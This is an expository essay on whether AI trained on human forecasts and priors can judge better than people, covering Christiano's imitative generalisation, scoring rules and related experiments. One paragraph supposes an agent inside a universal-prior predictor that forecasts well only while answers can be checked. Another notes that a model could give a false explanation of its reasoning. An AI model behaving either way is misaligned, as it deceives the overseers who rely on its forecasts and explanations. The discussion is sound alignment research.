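# Whether Machine Judgement Built on Human Judgement Can Exceed It: Aggregation, Amplification and the Human Prior

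## What it would mean to forecast better than any person

In some methods of training artificial intelligence (AI), people supply forecasts, ratings or reasoning, and a machine learns to reproduce these judgements and extend them to questions nobody has answered. The hope is that the machine will treat unfamiliar cases in ways that people endorse. Whether it can also judge better than the people it learned from is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. This matters in practice because developers are unlikely to stay with a safer method if an ordinary one forecasts better.

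*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) considers a set D of past questions with known answers, such as a few years of forecasts and their outcomes, and a set D* of questions about the coming years, which matter for planning and have no answers yet. If both sets are small, machine learning is unnecessary because a person can read all of D, draw the lessons, and then spend some time on each question in D*. When D holds billions of examples and the person has time for only a few pages, the usual remedy is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D*. Christiano objects that this replaces the person's background beliefs with a rather strange set of assumptions that come with the network.

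### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Those assumptions are called a prior, the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of getting those data if the hypothesis were true. The reasoner multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is what the reasoner should believe after seeing the data.

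*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership by the end of 2011. It did not. Suppose a forecaster facing this sort of question has two hypotheses about how often such changes happen before the deadline. Under hypothesis A they happen one time in five, and under hypothesis B one time in two. The forecaster starts with a probability of 70% on A and 30% on B, then looks at data D, which consists of three past questions that all came out "no".

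Under A the likelihood of three noes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and under B it is 0.125. Multiplying these by the priors of 70% and 30% gives 0.358 and 0.0375, which rescale to posteriors of about 91% and 9%. The forecast for the next question is the average of 20% and 50% weighted by those posteriors, or about 23%. A second forecaster who started with 30% on A and 70% on B and saw the same three noes would forecast about 31%.

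More data would close that gap. With thirty past questions, six of which came out "yes", both forecasts would be within a fraction of a point of 20%. But suppose we add hypothesis C, under which changes arrive one time in five up to the last date in D and one time in two after it. A and C give the same probability to everything in D, so D doesn't change their relative standing, however many questions it holds. On D*, A gives 20% and C gives 50%. Most people would call C contrived and give it very little weight unless they knew of some reason for a break at that date, and in either case their preference between A and C comes from the prior.

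A neural network also has to settle somewhere between A and C, and details of its training determine where. It may end up with the solution that has the smallest weights, the one that training finds most easily, or the one that holds up best when random parts of the network are dropped. Christiano thinks none of these is close to what a person would ideally believe after updating on D. In his view, networks therefore need more data than necessary and, more seriously, generalise in undesirable ways. He proposes using the human prior instead, meaning how plausible people would find hypotheses about a domain before studying the data, and training a model on the forecasts people make from that prior.

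### Scoring a forecast

Judging whether one forecaster is better than another requires a way to score forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the two standard methods to papers by Glenn Brier in 1950 and I. J. Good in 1952.

The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is (p − y)², where p is the probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Zero is again perfect, and worse forecasts score further below zero.

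The answer was "no", so a forecaster who put Serbia's chance at 20% gets a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04 and a logarithmic score of ln 0.8, or about −0.22. If the answer had been "yes", the same forecast would have scored 0.64 and −1.61.

The two rules penalise confident mistakes differently. If a forecaster says 1% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is −4.6. If the forecast was 0.01%, the Brier score rises only to 0.9998, while the logarithmic score doubles to −9.2. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

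Papers on scoring rules use different sign conventions, but the difference isn't substantive. Gneiting and Raftery treat every score as a reward, so higher is better, and their Brier score for a yes/no question is −2 times the one above. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work instead treats scores as losses, so lower is better.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. The logarithmic score is also directly tied to Bayesian updating, because a hypothesis's logarithmic scores over D sum to the logarithm of its likelihood. Hypothesis A scored ln 0.8 three times, for a total of −0.67, which is ln 0.512. A reasoner's posterior therefore depends only on how plausible each hypothesis looked at the start and how well it would have scored on the past.

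Comparing the scores of people or machines can mislead when they have answered different questions. A forecaster with no skill, who answers every question with the long-run frequency, gets a Brier score of 0.25 on questions that come out "yes" half the time. The same strategy gets 0.17 on questions that come out "yes" 21% of the time, the rate Satopää and colleagues used to mimic the tournament. The second score is better only because the questions are easier. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. A question is also easier the week before it resolves, so Satopää and colleagues ran their detailed comparisons on forecasts made 30 days before the outcome.

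### Better than which person

"Better than human" can refer to at least five different opponents.

The weakest human benchmark is a person with an hour and a few pages of background reading. Any system that has absorbed a large D has a fair chance of beating this person, but doing so would be little evidence of good judgement. Christiano claims little more than this for the basic version of his scheme. He concedes that its forecasts would be "human-level" only in a restrictive sense, and would be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D before turning to D*.

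The next comparison is with that practised person. Such people exist in many fields, but hardly any of them can have read a D of billions of items, so for the largest D the comparison is already partly hypothetical.

Another possible benchmark is the best person in a group, but it matters a great deal whether that person is chosen before or after the results are known. In a group of 75, roughly the median size for the tournament, somebody will come top partly by luck, and nobody could have known beforehand whom to consult. The tournament's organisers dealt with this sensibly by labelling the top 2% "superforecasters" at the end of each year and tracking how they did the following year. However, they also had the superforecasters work together, so the later results reflect collaboration as well as individual talent.

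A machine could forecast better than every individual and still do worse than a pooled group, because an average of many forecasts can beat most of the people who contributed to it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling random error, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also extract more information and reduce shared bias.

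The last person to consider is an idealised one who has unlimited time, has read all of D, has followed every argument to its end and has made no slips. No such person exists, but weaker versions appear in theoretical work. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a human who thinks for a year in a sealed room while a prediction system tries to predict the human's conclusion. The system's target is therefore a considered judgement that no person has yet reached.

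The question here is whether a machine that reasons from human background beliefs can forecast better than any practised person, however gifted, who has studied the same data. The idealised person matters because their beliefs would set the ceiling, if there is one. A machine that starts from the human prior and updates perfectly on D arrives at those same beliefs, and no others are better when judged by that prior. Real people fall some way short of that level, so a machine could beat them without exceeding it.

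Christiano has a sixth opponent in mind, an unaligned machine-learning system. Replying to a reader, he wrote that the goal is to be as good as such a system, "not just to be better than humans". The unaligned system has updated on the whole of D. If it forecasts better than the human-derived one, the safety gained by using human beliefs comes with a loss of accuracy.

### Where a machine's advantage could come from

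A machine might beat a practised forecaster because it has read more data, because its judgements contain less noise, because it does more computation on the same material, or because it starts from a better prior. A coin example from Satopää and colleagues shows how differently some of these advantages affect a score. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The table shows long-run average Brier scores calculated from this set-up.

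| What the forecaster knows or believes | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair; nothing about the tosses | always 0.25 | 0.188 |
| The coin is fair; the result of the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The same, plus an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0 or 1 | 0.250 |
| The coin lands heads 60% of the time; nothing about the tosses | always 0.36 | 0.200 |

Real information improves the score from 0.188 to 0.125. Noise more than cancels that improvement, so the forecaster in the third row scores worse than someone who has seen no toss, despite knowing everything the forecaster in the second row knows. In the last row, the mistaken belief about the coin does comparatively little harm.

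Real forecasters are very noisy. Satopää and colleagues estimate bias, information and noise separately for groups of forecasters, on a scale where perfect foresight is 1 unit of information. In a simulation meant to resemble the tournament's untrained individuals, they set information at 0.20 and noise at 1.00. Training in probabilistic reasoning was partly meant to reduce bias, by warning people against overconfidence and neglect of base rates, but estimated bias was 0.46 for untrained individuals and 0.45 for trained ones. The training helped by reducing noise. They conclude that noise reduction was the main reason each of the tournament's three interventions worked (training, teamwork and the grouping of top performers). Slides on the same results from the business school INSEAD (2023) add that bias mattered more when the outcome was still far off and information mattered more as it drew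 near.

These estimates depend on a model that assumes people are unaware of their own noise and bias. Forecasters who knew how noisy they were would shade their forecasts towards the base rate, and the model could not distinguish them from steady forecasters with less information. The assumption seems plausible for people who are trying to get a good score, but it is still an assumption. Even if the estimates are heavily discounted, a machine that knew no more than a typical forecaster but was much less noisy would probably beat that forecaster comfortably.

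The advantage of more computation is harder to illustrate with coins. It matters when a forecaster already has all the premises but must work to reach the conclusion. The human in the sealed room, for example, needs a year to reach a view that a fast enough machine might reach in an afternoon.

None of these three advantages is philosophically troubling, because the person the machine outperforms can recognise each of them. Someone who has read a tenth of D will usually grant that the rest might change their mind. People who give different answers to the same question on Monday and Thursday do not defend the difference. A person shown a valid argument they had missed can check it, at least if it is short enough. In each case the person would have reached the machine's forecast with more reading, more care or more time, so it is an improvement by the person's own standards.

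A machine might also forecast better because it has a better prior, but that is harder to establish. Hypotheses A and C agree on all of D. Suppose that people give C almost no weight and a machine gives it a lot. Reading more of D cannot settle who is right, and neither can more careful reasoning, since both sides may already have reasoned perfectly from their priors. If people judge the machine's prior by their own, they will find it worse by exactly the amount that it differs. If they wait for the answers to D*, the scores will favour one side, but by then those questions belong to D and the forecasts are useless for planning. Christiano calls this step beyond the human level "a central philosophical issue" and separates it from the engineering difficulties, about which he is fairly optimistic.

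The line between computation and prior is less sharp than it sounds. People's sense of what is plausible usually changes after a month of thought, and some of that change comes from reasoning alone, with no new data. For example, a person who at first takes C seriously may come to see that endless rival hypotheses put the break at other dates, and that they cannot all have much weight. Whether that person has acquired a better prior or only worked out what the old one implied depends partly on how we define a prior. If most apparent defects in the human prior are of this kind, more thinking will repair them, and the limit on machine judgement is higher than it looks, set by whatever defects remain after unlimited thought.

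## How a machine can be trained to reason from human background beliefs

Beth Barnes, who worked on this problem with Christiano at OpenAI, uses photographs of dogs to show what can go wrong with a neural network's prior. Suppose D consists of photographs with breed labels, and every husky in it is standing on snow. D* consists of photographs without labels, and some of its huskies are on grass. One possible rule is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half has a lot of white pixels. Both rules give the right answer throughout D, so the data cannot distinguish between them, just as they could not distinguish between hypotheses A and C. A network may well learn the snow rule, and it will then mislabel the huskies on grass.

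People who could not name a single breed would still reject the snow rule, because they know that a breed label refers to the animal and not the ground under it. Christiano wants machines to generalise from this kind of background knowledge.

Christiano argues that a poor prior in the network would hold safe systems back more than unsafe ones, because it does more damage on some questions than on others. That would make it a safety problem even though both kinds of system will presumably use neural networks. A system that is supposed to look after people's interests will probably have to answer the questions on which it does badly, but a system with simple aims may never need to.

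Christiano also worries about universal priors, which give some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Given enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same predictions. But with limited data, the program that predicts best may contain a reasoning agent that works out what kind of world it is probably in and uses that as a better prior. The forecasts on D* would then depend on what the agent wants, and it might forecast well only while somebody can check the answers. Christiano finds this argument convincing in theory but is unsure how serious the problem is in practice. He would prefer to solve it by giving the whole system a prior so good that no agent inside it could do better.

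### From hiring a forecaster to searching for a text

Christiano builds his scheme from two easier cases. If D and D* are both small, a hired forecaster can forecast all of D*. If D is small but D* is large, a developer can pay people to forecast a random sample of D*, train a model to predict their forecasts, and use it to forecast the rest. In this case, people do all the generalising from old questions to new ones.

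One reader objected that the same problem arises again, because the model that predicts people's forecasts is also a neural network with a strange prior. Christiano replied that the strange prior does little harm here because the sample comes at random from D*, so the model gets the same kind of question during and after training. It never has to extrapolate to huskies on grass, because people have already labelled some of them.

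Another reader pointed out that random sampling doesn't protect against rare disasters. Suppose people make forecasts for 1,000 training questions and the model then answers 10,000 more. A model that gave a catastrophic answer one time in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepts that a random sample guarantees only that the answers are good on average, and that developers would need other methods to deal with rare failures. He argues that without the human forecasts they would not even know which answers were good.

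The full scheme is for cases where D is too large for anyone to study. Christiano introduces a background text, Z, of a few pages, which might contain explicit models for extrapolating trends, a few important assumptions, and estimates of various quantities. For questions about the European Union, it might include estimates of how often governments miss their own deadlines and how much a minister's public promise changes the odds. The scheme has four steps.

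1. People judge how plausible different texts are before seeing the data. They will probably find it easier to compare two texts than to put a number on one. A model learns to predict these judgements, and its output is Prior(Z).
2. People take a text as given and forecast individual questions from D and D*. A model, f(y|x, Z), learns to predict the probability that people would give to answer y on question x if they accepted Z.
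3. A computer searches for the text Z* that has the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z), where the sum runs over all the questions in D and their actual answers. As the search moves to new texts, people judge those texts and forecast with them, so that both models stay accurate.
4. People read Z* and forecast a random sample of D*. A model learns to imitate these forecasts and answers the rest.

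Barnes calls this imitative generalisation, because people carry the lessons of D over to D* and the machine imitates them. Nobody has to look at more than one question at a time, and the machine goes through billions. If Z* is "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", with similar notes on other breeds, people can use it to label the huskies on grass correctly, even though they have never studied D.

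Training f is the easiest part to get wrong. Developers train it to match people's forecasts, not the outcomes in D, which affect only the choice of Z. If developers also trained f on the outcomes, it could learn to look for white pixels whatever the text said, and the search for Z could score well without finding a useful text. When f matches people's forecasts, snow can improve the score only through a text that tells people to look for snow. People will find that text implausible, so it will score lower under Prior(Z).

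In imitative generalisation, a text scores well only if people can use it to make good forecasts. A simpler proposal would train a model to forecast well and explain itself, and penalise it for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes objects that nothing would force such explanations to match the model's actual reasoning. A model could rely on the snow but give fur as its explanation.

### How data can overrule the people who supplied the prior

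Suppose D consists of past questions about European Union decisions, and the search is comparing two texts. According to Z₁, governments vote mostly according to their economic interests, and people give this a prior of 0.5. According to Z₂, the result depends mostly on which country chairs the meeting, and people give this a prior of only 0.01. For each question in D, people who accept Z₁ put a probability of 0.6 on what happened, while people who accept Z₂ put 0.8 on it. The table gives the quantity that the search maximises, using natural logarithms.

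| Number of questions in D | Score of Z₁ | Score of Z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −4.61 |
| 13 | −7.33 | −7.51 |
| 14 | −7.84 | −7.73 |
| 30 | −16.02 | −11.30 |

Z₂ starts 3.91 behind and gains 0.29 with each question, so it takes the lead at the 14th. After 30 questions its posterior probability is more than 100 times that of Z₁. Even if people gave Z₂ a prior of one in a million, it would take the lead at the 46th question. People would then be forecasting, in the scheme's last step, from a text they had thought close to absurd.

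This bears on whether human beliefs set a ceiling, because the people who supply the prior decide how much evidence each conclusion needs, not which conclusion the machine reaches. When D contains billions of examples, a hypothesis that predicts even slightly better than its rivals will usually get enough evidence. A later section on correcting the prior with outcomes gives the general limit on how much harm a poor prior can do.

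The prior determines the final choice only where two texts fit D equally well, as the wolf rule and the snow rule do, or where people gave a text a prior of exactly zero. A text with a zero prior could never be chosen, however well it predicted.

After 14 questions, the posterior probabilities of Z₁ and Z₂ are about 47% and 53% if we ignore all other texts, so it would be foolish to forecast as though Z₂ were certain. Christiano therefore intends Z to describe a spread of beliefs rather than a single hypothesis. His example is a text that says R0, the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of an epidemic, is "uniform between 2 and 3".

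For a text of this sort, Prior(Z) is a penalty for how far its probabilities have moved from the ones people started with, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the fit to D is averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by the probabilities that Z gives them, the highest-scoring Z is the exact Bayesian posterior. In the example, that text would give Z₁ a 47% chance and Z₂ a 53% chance. Barnes makes the same point more generally, saying that with this penalty the procedure gives the same result as a person who had correctly updated on all of D.

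### Harder to train, and only human-level

Christiano sees two main problems with this basic scheme. One is that the search for Z* may be much harder than ordinary training. A neural network learns through small changes to its weights that reduce its error, but Z* is text, and words can't be adjusted in tiny steps. The model f is also harder to train than an ordinary network, since it must predict how people would forecast under many different texts, and the search for Z must happen at the same time.

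He suggests some ways to make this easier. People could write candidate texts, or suggest small changes to the current one, and a model could learn to produce similar suggestions. The computer would then search within that model's internal representation, where small steps are possible. And f only has to be accurate for texts close to the current Z.

Barnes adds that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Most people would rather learn to recognise a breed from a few pictures than from a description, and workers who check a list of features may do worse than workers who just recognise the dog. She thinks the search would probably need something richer than text, such as diagrams of each breed's key features.

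The other problem is that the basic scheme falls short of a person who has practised on D for years, because much of what such a person learns wouldn't fit on the few pages of Z. A network trained directly on D might also do better, at least when the questions in D* are the same kind as those in D. Christiano thinks a safe method should match the network in that case, but the basic scheme doesn't guarantee this.

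This limit on the forecasts comes from how much a person can read and how well they can use it. People's initial sense of what was plausible did not stop Z₂ from winning. Christiano proposes to get past the limit by letting Z grow into something like a library, too large for anyone to read, and having machines help people judge and use it. A later section examines whether that can work.

### Whether examples are enough to pass on a prior

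Several experiments have tested parts of the scheme, mostly on small puzzles. In 2022 Kumar, Correa and colleagues found, in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, that the shortcut of training an ordinary network on examples that reflect human expectations can fail to teach it those expectations.

Kumar and colleagues began by collecting examples of what people expect. Each participant saw a four-by-four grid of red and white tiles with one tile covered, and guessed its colour on the assumption that a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next participant saw the resulting grid with a different tile covered. After enough guesses, a pattern turns up about as often as people find it plausible, so the grids amount to a sample from the human prior. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the covered tiles with over 99% accuracy,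 and repeated the procedure with the network in place of people. This gave them a second set of grids with similar statistics that reflected the network's predictions instead of human expectations.

The test was a game in which a player uncovers tiles one at a time, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the machine grids. A learning agent did better on the machine grids, even though it had trained only on human grids. The agent had learned something from the human grids, but evidently not what people know about them.

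The researchers then gave the agent a second task during training, which was to predict a numerical summary of descriptions that other people had written of each grid, such as "like an uneven U shape". The agent now did better on human grids than on machine grids, as people do. Computer-generated descriptions that listed the row and column of every red tile did not have this effect, even though they specified the grid completely. The abstract ideas in the human descriptions, such as lines, shapes and letters, seem to have made the difference. Kumar and colleagues got a similar result without any human language by using short computer programs that drew the grids from reusable parts.

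This supports Christiano's view that a human prior needs deliberate effort to instil. The expectations the agent learned from human descriptions helped it on patterns that people had produced, but made it do worse than the original agent on the machine grids. If the same holds for larger problems, a human prior will help on D* only to the extent that D* resembles the world people expect.

### Searching for hypotheses that people can read

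Recent work with language models gives some idea of how hard it is to search for a text. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) starts with ten hypotheses in plain English. At each step, a language model applies a hypothesis to some examples and uses the errors to propose a revision. The program always accepts a revision that fits the examples better. It sometimes accepts one that fits worse, but less often the worse the fit. A second version also gives the best-fitting hypotheses more weight in the final prediction and replaces the weakest hypotheses with copies of the best.

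One of their tests was to discover the hidden rule that a list of four whole numbers belongs to class 1 if its digits add up to an even number. The weighted version classified new lists with 100% accuracy in all three trials. An older method, which keeps only one hypothesis and accepts every revision, averaged 87%. Running the older method five times and combining the results by an equal vote lowered accuracy to 67%, although in every trial at least one of the five runs had a perfect score. The runs that missed the rule outnumbered those that found it, and an equal vote does not account for how well each hypothesis fitted the data.

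The method took about 15 times as long as a single run of the older method, which is itself slow. On fitting a straight line to noisy points, which standard statistics does almost instantly, the average squared error was 1.00 for one version and 2.43 for the other. Zhang and colleagues think the method suits classification and rule discovery better than precise numerical prediction. They tried only small artificial problems and used a language model that was already two years old, so a better model might narrow the gap. Still, the results so far support Christiano's concern that searching over texts is harder than ordinary training.

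This method also differs from Christiano's scheme in that it leaves the prior out when deciding whether to accept a revision. The prior is the language model's own tendency to write some hypotheses more often than others. The program leaves it out because it can draw hypotheses from the prior but has no practical way to calculate how probable a given one is. Plausibility therefore affects only which hypotheses the model proposes, and the program accepts or rejects them on their fit to the data alone. If the model proposed the snow rule, the program would keep it as readily as the wolf rule. The experiments couldn't reveal this kind of failure, because the training and test examples came from the same source.

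Two other methods were tested on data of a different kind from their training data. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) use a language model to propose concepts that people can understand, extract them from images, text or tables, and supply the prior over them. A simple statistical model then makes predictions from a few of these concepts. They report that the method handles examples unlike those in training better than its rivals do, and that in some settings it is more accurate than models that people cannot interpret. This is encouraging because it suggests that readable hypotheses do not always reduce accuracy.

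*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, a system that proposes hypotheses about social data and tests them. One of its hypotheses was that pictures are more memorable if they show human faces in unexpected contexts. ExperiGen had the highest accuracy on nine of ten test sets, some from the same source as the training data and others from a different source, period or subject area. It also did 10–12% better than a language model asked directly for the answers, so it had learned something from the data that was not already in the language model's prior. But it was compared only with other hypothesis generators and with language models answering directly, and not with a conventional network trained on the same data, which is the comparison that matters most to Christiano.

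In all three systems, the prior comes from a language model. The model was trained on human writing, so its prior probably resembles ours to some degree. This is a weaker link to human beliefs than having people judge the hypotheses, as Christiano proposes.

### Fitting a model to what people say

Other researchers have trained models on people's answers. In an experiment reported in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), people learned a made-up language of instructions, where words like "dax" and "lug" stood for symbols and other words combined them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the answers of 166 participants. This resembles the training of f in Christiano's scheme, since the model is trained to match what people answered, whether or not they were right.

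*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes the system most similar to the scheme as a whole. A language model looks at some examples and proposes up to about a hundred hypotheses in English. The system weights each hypothesis by its prior multiplied by its likelihood, then predicts by averaging over them. Ellis adjusts the prior until the system's predictions match the answers that people gave after seeing the same examples, rather than asking people how plausible each hypothesis is.

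In his first test, the number game, people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which other numbers up to 100 follow it too. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that the rule is powers of two, though they allow some chance that other even numbers belong.

If the examples are random draws from the numbers that fit the rule, each one has a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers" and 1/6 under "powers of two", counting from 2 to 64. Over four examples, the data favour powers of two by a factor of about 4,800. But each example has a probability of 1/4 under the rule "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else", so the data favour this rule over powers of two by a factor of about 5. People reject this rule because it is contrived, and only the prior can stop a machine from accepting it.

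The second test used data on 1,596 people who had tried to learn 112 concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest object". Some were hard, and most people never learned them. After Ellis fitted the prior to people's answers, the system accounted for 81% of the variation in answers left out of the fitting, and its accuracy came within 3% of people's. GPT-4 without Bayesian inference did much worse on both measures. A prior taken directly from a language model also did badly, apparently because it depended more on a hypothesis's wording than on its meaning.

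Ambiguous wording is a problem for any scheme that relies on texts. *From Reasoning to Learning*, a 2025 survey of hypothesis discovery with language models, points out that a hypothesis in a formal language permits inferences that are guaranteed to be sound. English gives no such guarantee, so Ellis had a language model translate each hypothesis into a computer program before testing it against the examples. In Christiano's scheme, people would interpret Z, and if two of them read it differently, f would learn some mixture of their readings.

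The prior that Ellis extracted carried over to concepts it had not been fitted to. He invented two new concepts, shapes with the most common colour and shapes with the least common colour, and tested them on 16 new participants. The system correctly predicted that people would learn both quickly. An older kind of system, which forms its hypotheses from 28 logical building blocks, could not learn either concept because neither could be expressed with those blocks.

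The system also picked up people's mistakes. For one concept, the right answer was the largest object, but only if it was blue. Many people seem to have learned "the largest of the blue objects" instead, and so did the system. When Ellis adjusted the prior to maximize correct answers rather than to match people's answers, the system became slightly more accurate than people but worse at predicting what they would say.

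## By what standard one prior is better than another

Forecast results come too late to help anyone who has to choose a prior before the answers to D* are known, and judging priors by those results also rewards luck. The best possible score on D* goes to a prior that gave a probability of 1 to everything that then happened, even though holding that prior beforehand would have seemed unreasonable. To separate a good prior from a lucky one, we would need to know how each would do across all the ways D* might have turned out, weighted by how probable those ways were, and those weights are themselves a prior.

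Different scoring rules can also rank forecasters differently, even when the outcomes are known. Suppose that exactly one of ten events happens. A forecaster who gave each event a 0.1% chance gets an average Brier score of about 0.10, which beats the 0.13 of a forecaster who gave each a 30% chance. But the second forecaster does better on the logarithmic score, averaging −0.44 against the first's −0.69.

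### Why coherent forecasters prefer their own beliefs

People can compare the scores they expect before the answers arrive. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and announces a probability of q, expects a Brier score of

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

The last term is zero only when q is 0.7, so this person expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. Saying 70% is also better under the logarithmic score, where the expected scores are −0.61 for 70% and −0.76 for 90%. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts.

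Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score from reporting the probabilities they believe. With the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes an event is 90% likely expects a score of 0.09 from saying 90% and 0.13 from saying 70%. The same applies to whole priors. Forecasters are coherent if their probabilities obey the rules of probability, and coherent forecasters never expect a rival with fixed forecasts to beat them. If the rival is also coherent, the rival doesn't expect to lose either.

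Hypotheses A and C agree about all of D but differ about D*. People who are sure of A forecast 20% for each question in D*, while a machine that puts all its probability on C forecasts 50%. If A is true, the people's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the machine's is 0.25. If C is true, the machine's is 0.25 and the people's is 0.34. Each prior therefore favours its own forecasts by 0.09, and neither calculation contains a mistake. If this were the only way to compare priors, nobody could ever recognise one better than their own.

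### Deferring to someone who knows more

The result holds only for fixed rivals, whose forecasts do not depend on anything the person is unsure about. The table shows what someone who gives an event a 50% chance should expect from different rivals.

| Whose forecast the person uses | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Their own, always 50% | 0.25 |
| A rival who always says 80% | 0.34 |
| A rival who tosses a coin and says 80% or 20% | 0.34 |
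| An expert whose signal is right 80% of the time, and who says 80% or 20% accordingly | 0.16 |

The coin-tosser and the expert give the same two forecasts equally often, but only the expert's forecasts are related to whether the event will happen. Both rivals' forecasts are always 30 percentage points from the person's own. The person should expect a rival's score to be 0.09 worse than their own if they think this difference carries no information, and 0.09 better if they think it is all information.

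I. J. Good, who introduced the logarithmic score, gave a general argument in 1967 that free evidence is worth having. The option that seemed best before looking at the evidence is still available afterwards, and a person will drop it only if another now seems better. So anyone who will update correctly on free evidence should not expect to lose by looking at it.

Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from 1984, applies a similar idea to a person's own future opinions. If you learn that tomorrow you will give an event probability r, you should give it probability r today. Exceptions include people who expect to be drunk tomorrow. Philosophers use the same rule for experts, so if you learn that an expert's probability is r, yours should be r too.

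Kevin Dorst and his co-authors showed in 2021 that this rule fails for modest experts, meaning experts who are unsure how far to trust themselves. Suppose you learn all of an expert's probabilities. You are now certain what they are, and the rule requires you to believe whatever the expert believes. You can follow it only if the expert is also certain what those probabilities are, and many good experts are not.

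Dorst and his co-authors propose a weaker condition. For any quantity and any number t, if you learn that the expert's estimate of the quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. They prove that people who meet this condition would rather let the expert's opinions guide any decision than rely on their own, and that such people always expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own. This is a precise sense in which someone can regard another person's beliefs as better.

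Deferring to an expert works most easily when the expert has seen more data. But a machine and a person who have studied the same data might still differ in their priors. In 2004, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished a "database-expert", who has more evidence, from an "analyst-expert", who is better at judging what the evidence supports. Deferring to an analyst-expert can also make sense, but only if there is some reason to think that the analyst's judgements track the truth.

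A machine's record in other fields could supply that reason. Suppose the machine often guesses whether a trend will break. People think there is a 10% chance that its guesses are right 80% of the time, and a 90% chance that they are no better than coin tosses. If 16 of its last 20 guesses were right, the chance that it is right 80% of the time rises from 10% to 84%. The next time the machine guesses that a trend will break, people should put the chance at about 75%. Their own prior, updated on the machine's record, would then give them reason to follow the machine's prior.

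This doesn't remove the original difficulty. The record has to include trends that did break, since success on D cannot distinguish A from C. People can also only use their own prior to judge whether skill in other fields carries over to D*.

### More thought without more data

People can also improve their probabilities just by thinking, without observing anything new about the world. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* uses 113,327 as an example when discussing what it would mean for a computation to know that a number is prime. About 9% of whole numbers of this size are prime, so 9% is a reasonable first guess. Anyone who notices that 113,327 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 should raise this to about 32%. Dividing it by each of the 67 primes up to 331 shows that it is prime. The Brier score falls from 0.83 to 0.46 and then to zero.

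A perfectly coherent forecaster would have been certain from the beginning, because the rules of probability require certainty about every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience. People are not logically omniscient, so the proof that coherent forecasters prefer their own beliefs does not strictly apply to them. To someone who has not done the division, its result is much like the expert's signal. They expect a score of about 0.08 if they guess 9%, and zero if they do the division first.

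Priors over hypotheses about the world can improve in the same way. One of Christiano's examples is a universal prior built on a terrible programming language, in which every character must appear ten times in a row to have any effect. Longer programs are less probable under this prior. If a hypothesis takes 200 characters in a sensible language, it takes 2,000 in the terrible one. But if an interpreter for the sensible language can be written in 1,000 characters of the terrible one, the interpreter and the 200-character program together take only 1,200. The prior therefore ends up giving more probability to programs that begin by setting up a better prior, and a reasoner who foresaw this could have started with the better language.

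Christiano thinks an intelligent reasoner could do much more than this before seeing any data. For example, it could set aside every hypothesis under which it would not exist, which he says removes the overwhelming majority of programs. He wants a prior that no agent inside it could improve on. This aim also works as a test, and it is attractive because it needs no outside judge. But the test can detect only defects that reasoning reveals, and A and C might both survive any amount of reasoning.

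### Where ideal reflection would end

Another standard is ideal reflection, the unlimited thinking of the idealised person in the first section. One prior would be better than another for a given person if that person would prefer it after such reflection. Christiano relies on something similar when he says a system's prior should be competitive by the standards of the prior we really endorse, which he admits is inaccessible. People can be wrong about their own priors under this standard, so those priors can be improved, and the standard does not depend on how D* turns out.

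Reflection may not have a single end point. Two copies of the same person could think about hypothesis C and reach different views. One starts by reading about currencies and governments that seemed stable until the week they collapsed, and comes to see a long steady run as weak evidence that the run will continue. The other starts by reading about the many people who predicted collapses that never came, and comes to see C as a familiar kind of mistake. Each later reads what the other has read, but interprets it in light of the view they have already formed.

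Perfect Bayesian reasoners would not come to disagree in this way, because updating on two facts gives the same result in either order. However, reflection is supposed to do much that Bayesian updating does not, such as help people decide which concepts to use, which hypotheses to consider, and what makes an argument good. There is no general proof that people who work on these questions in a different order will end up agreeing.

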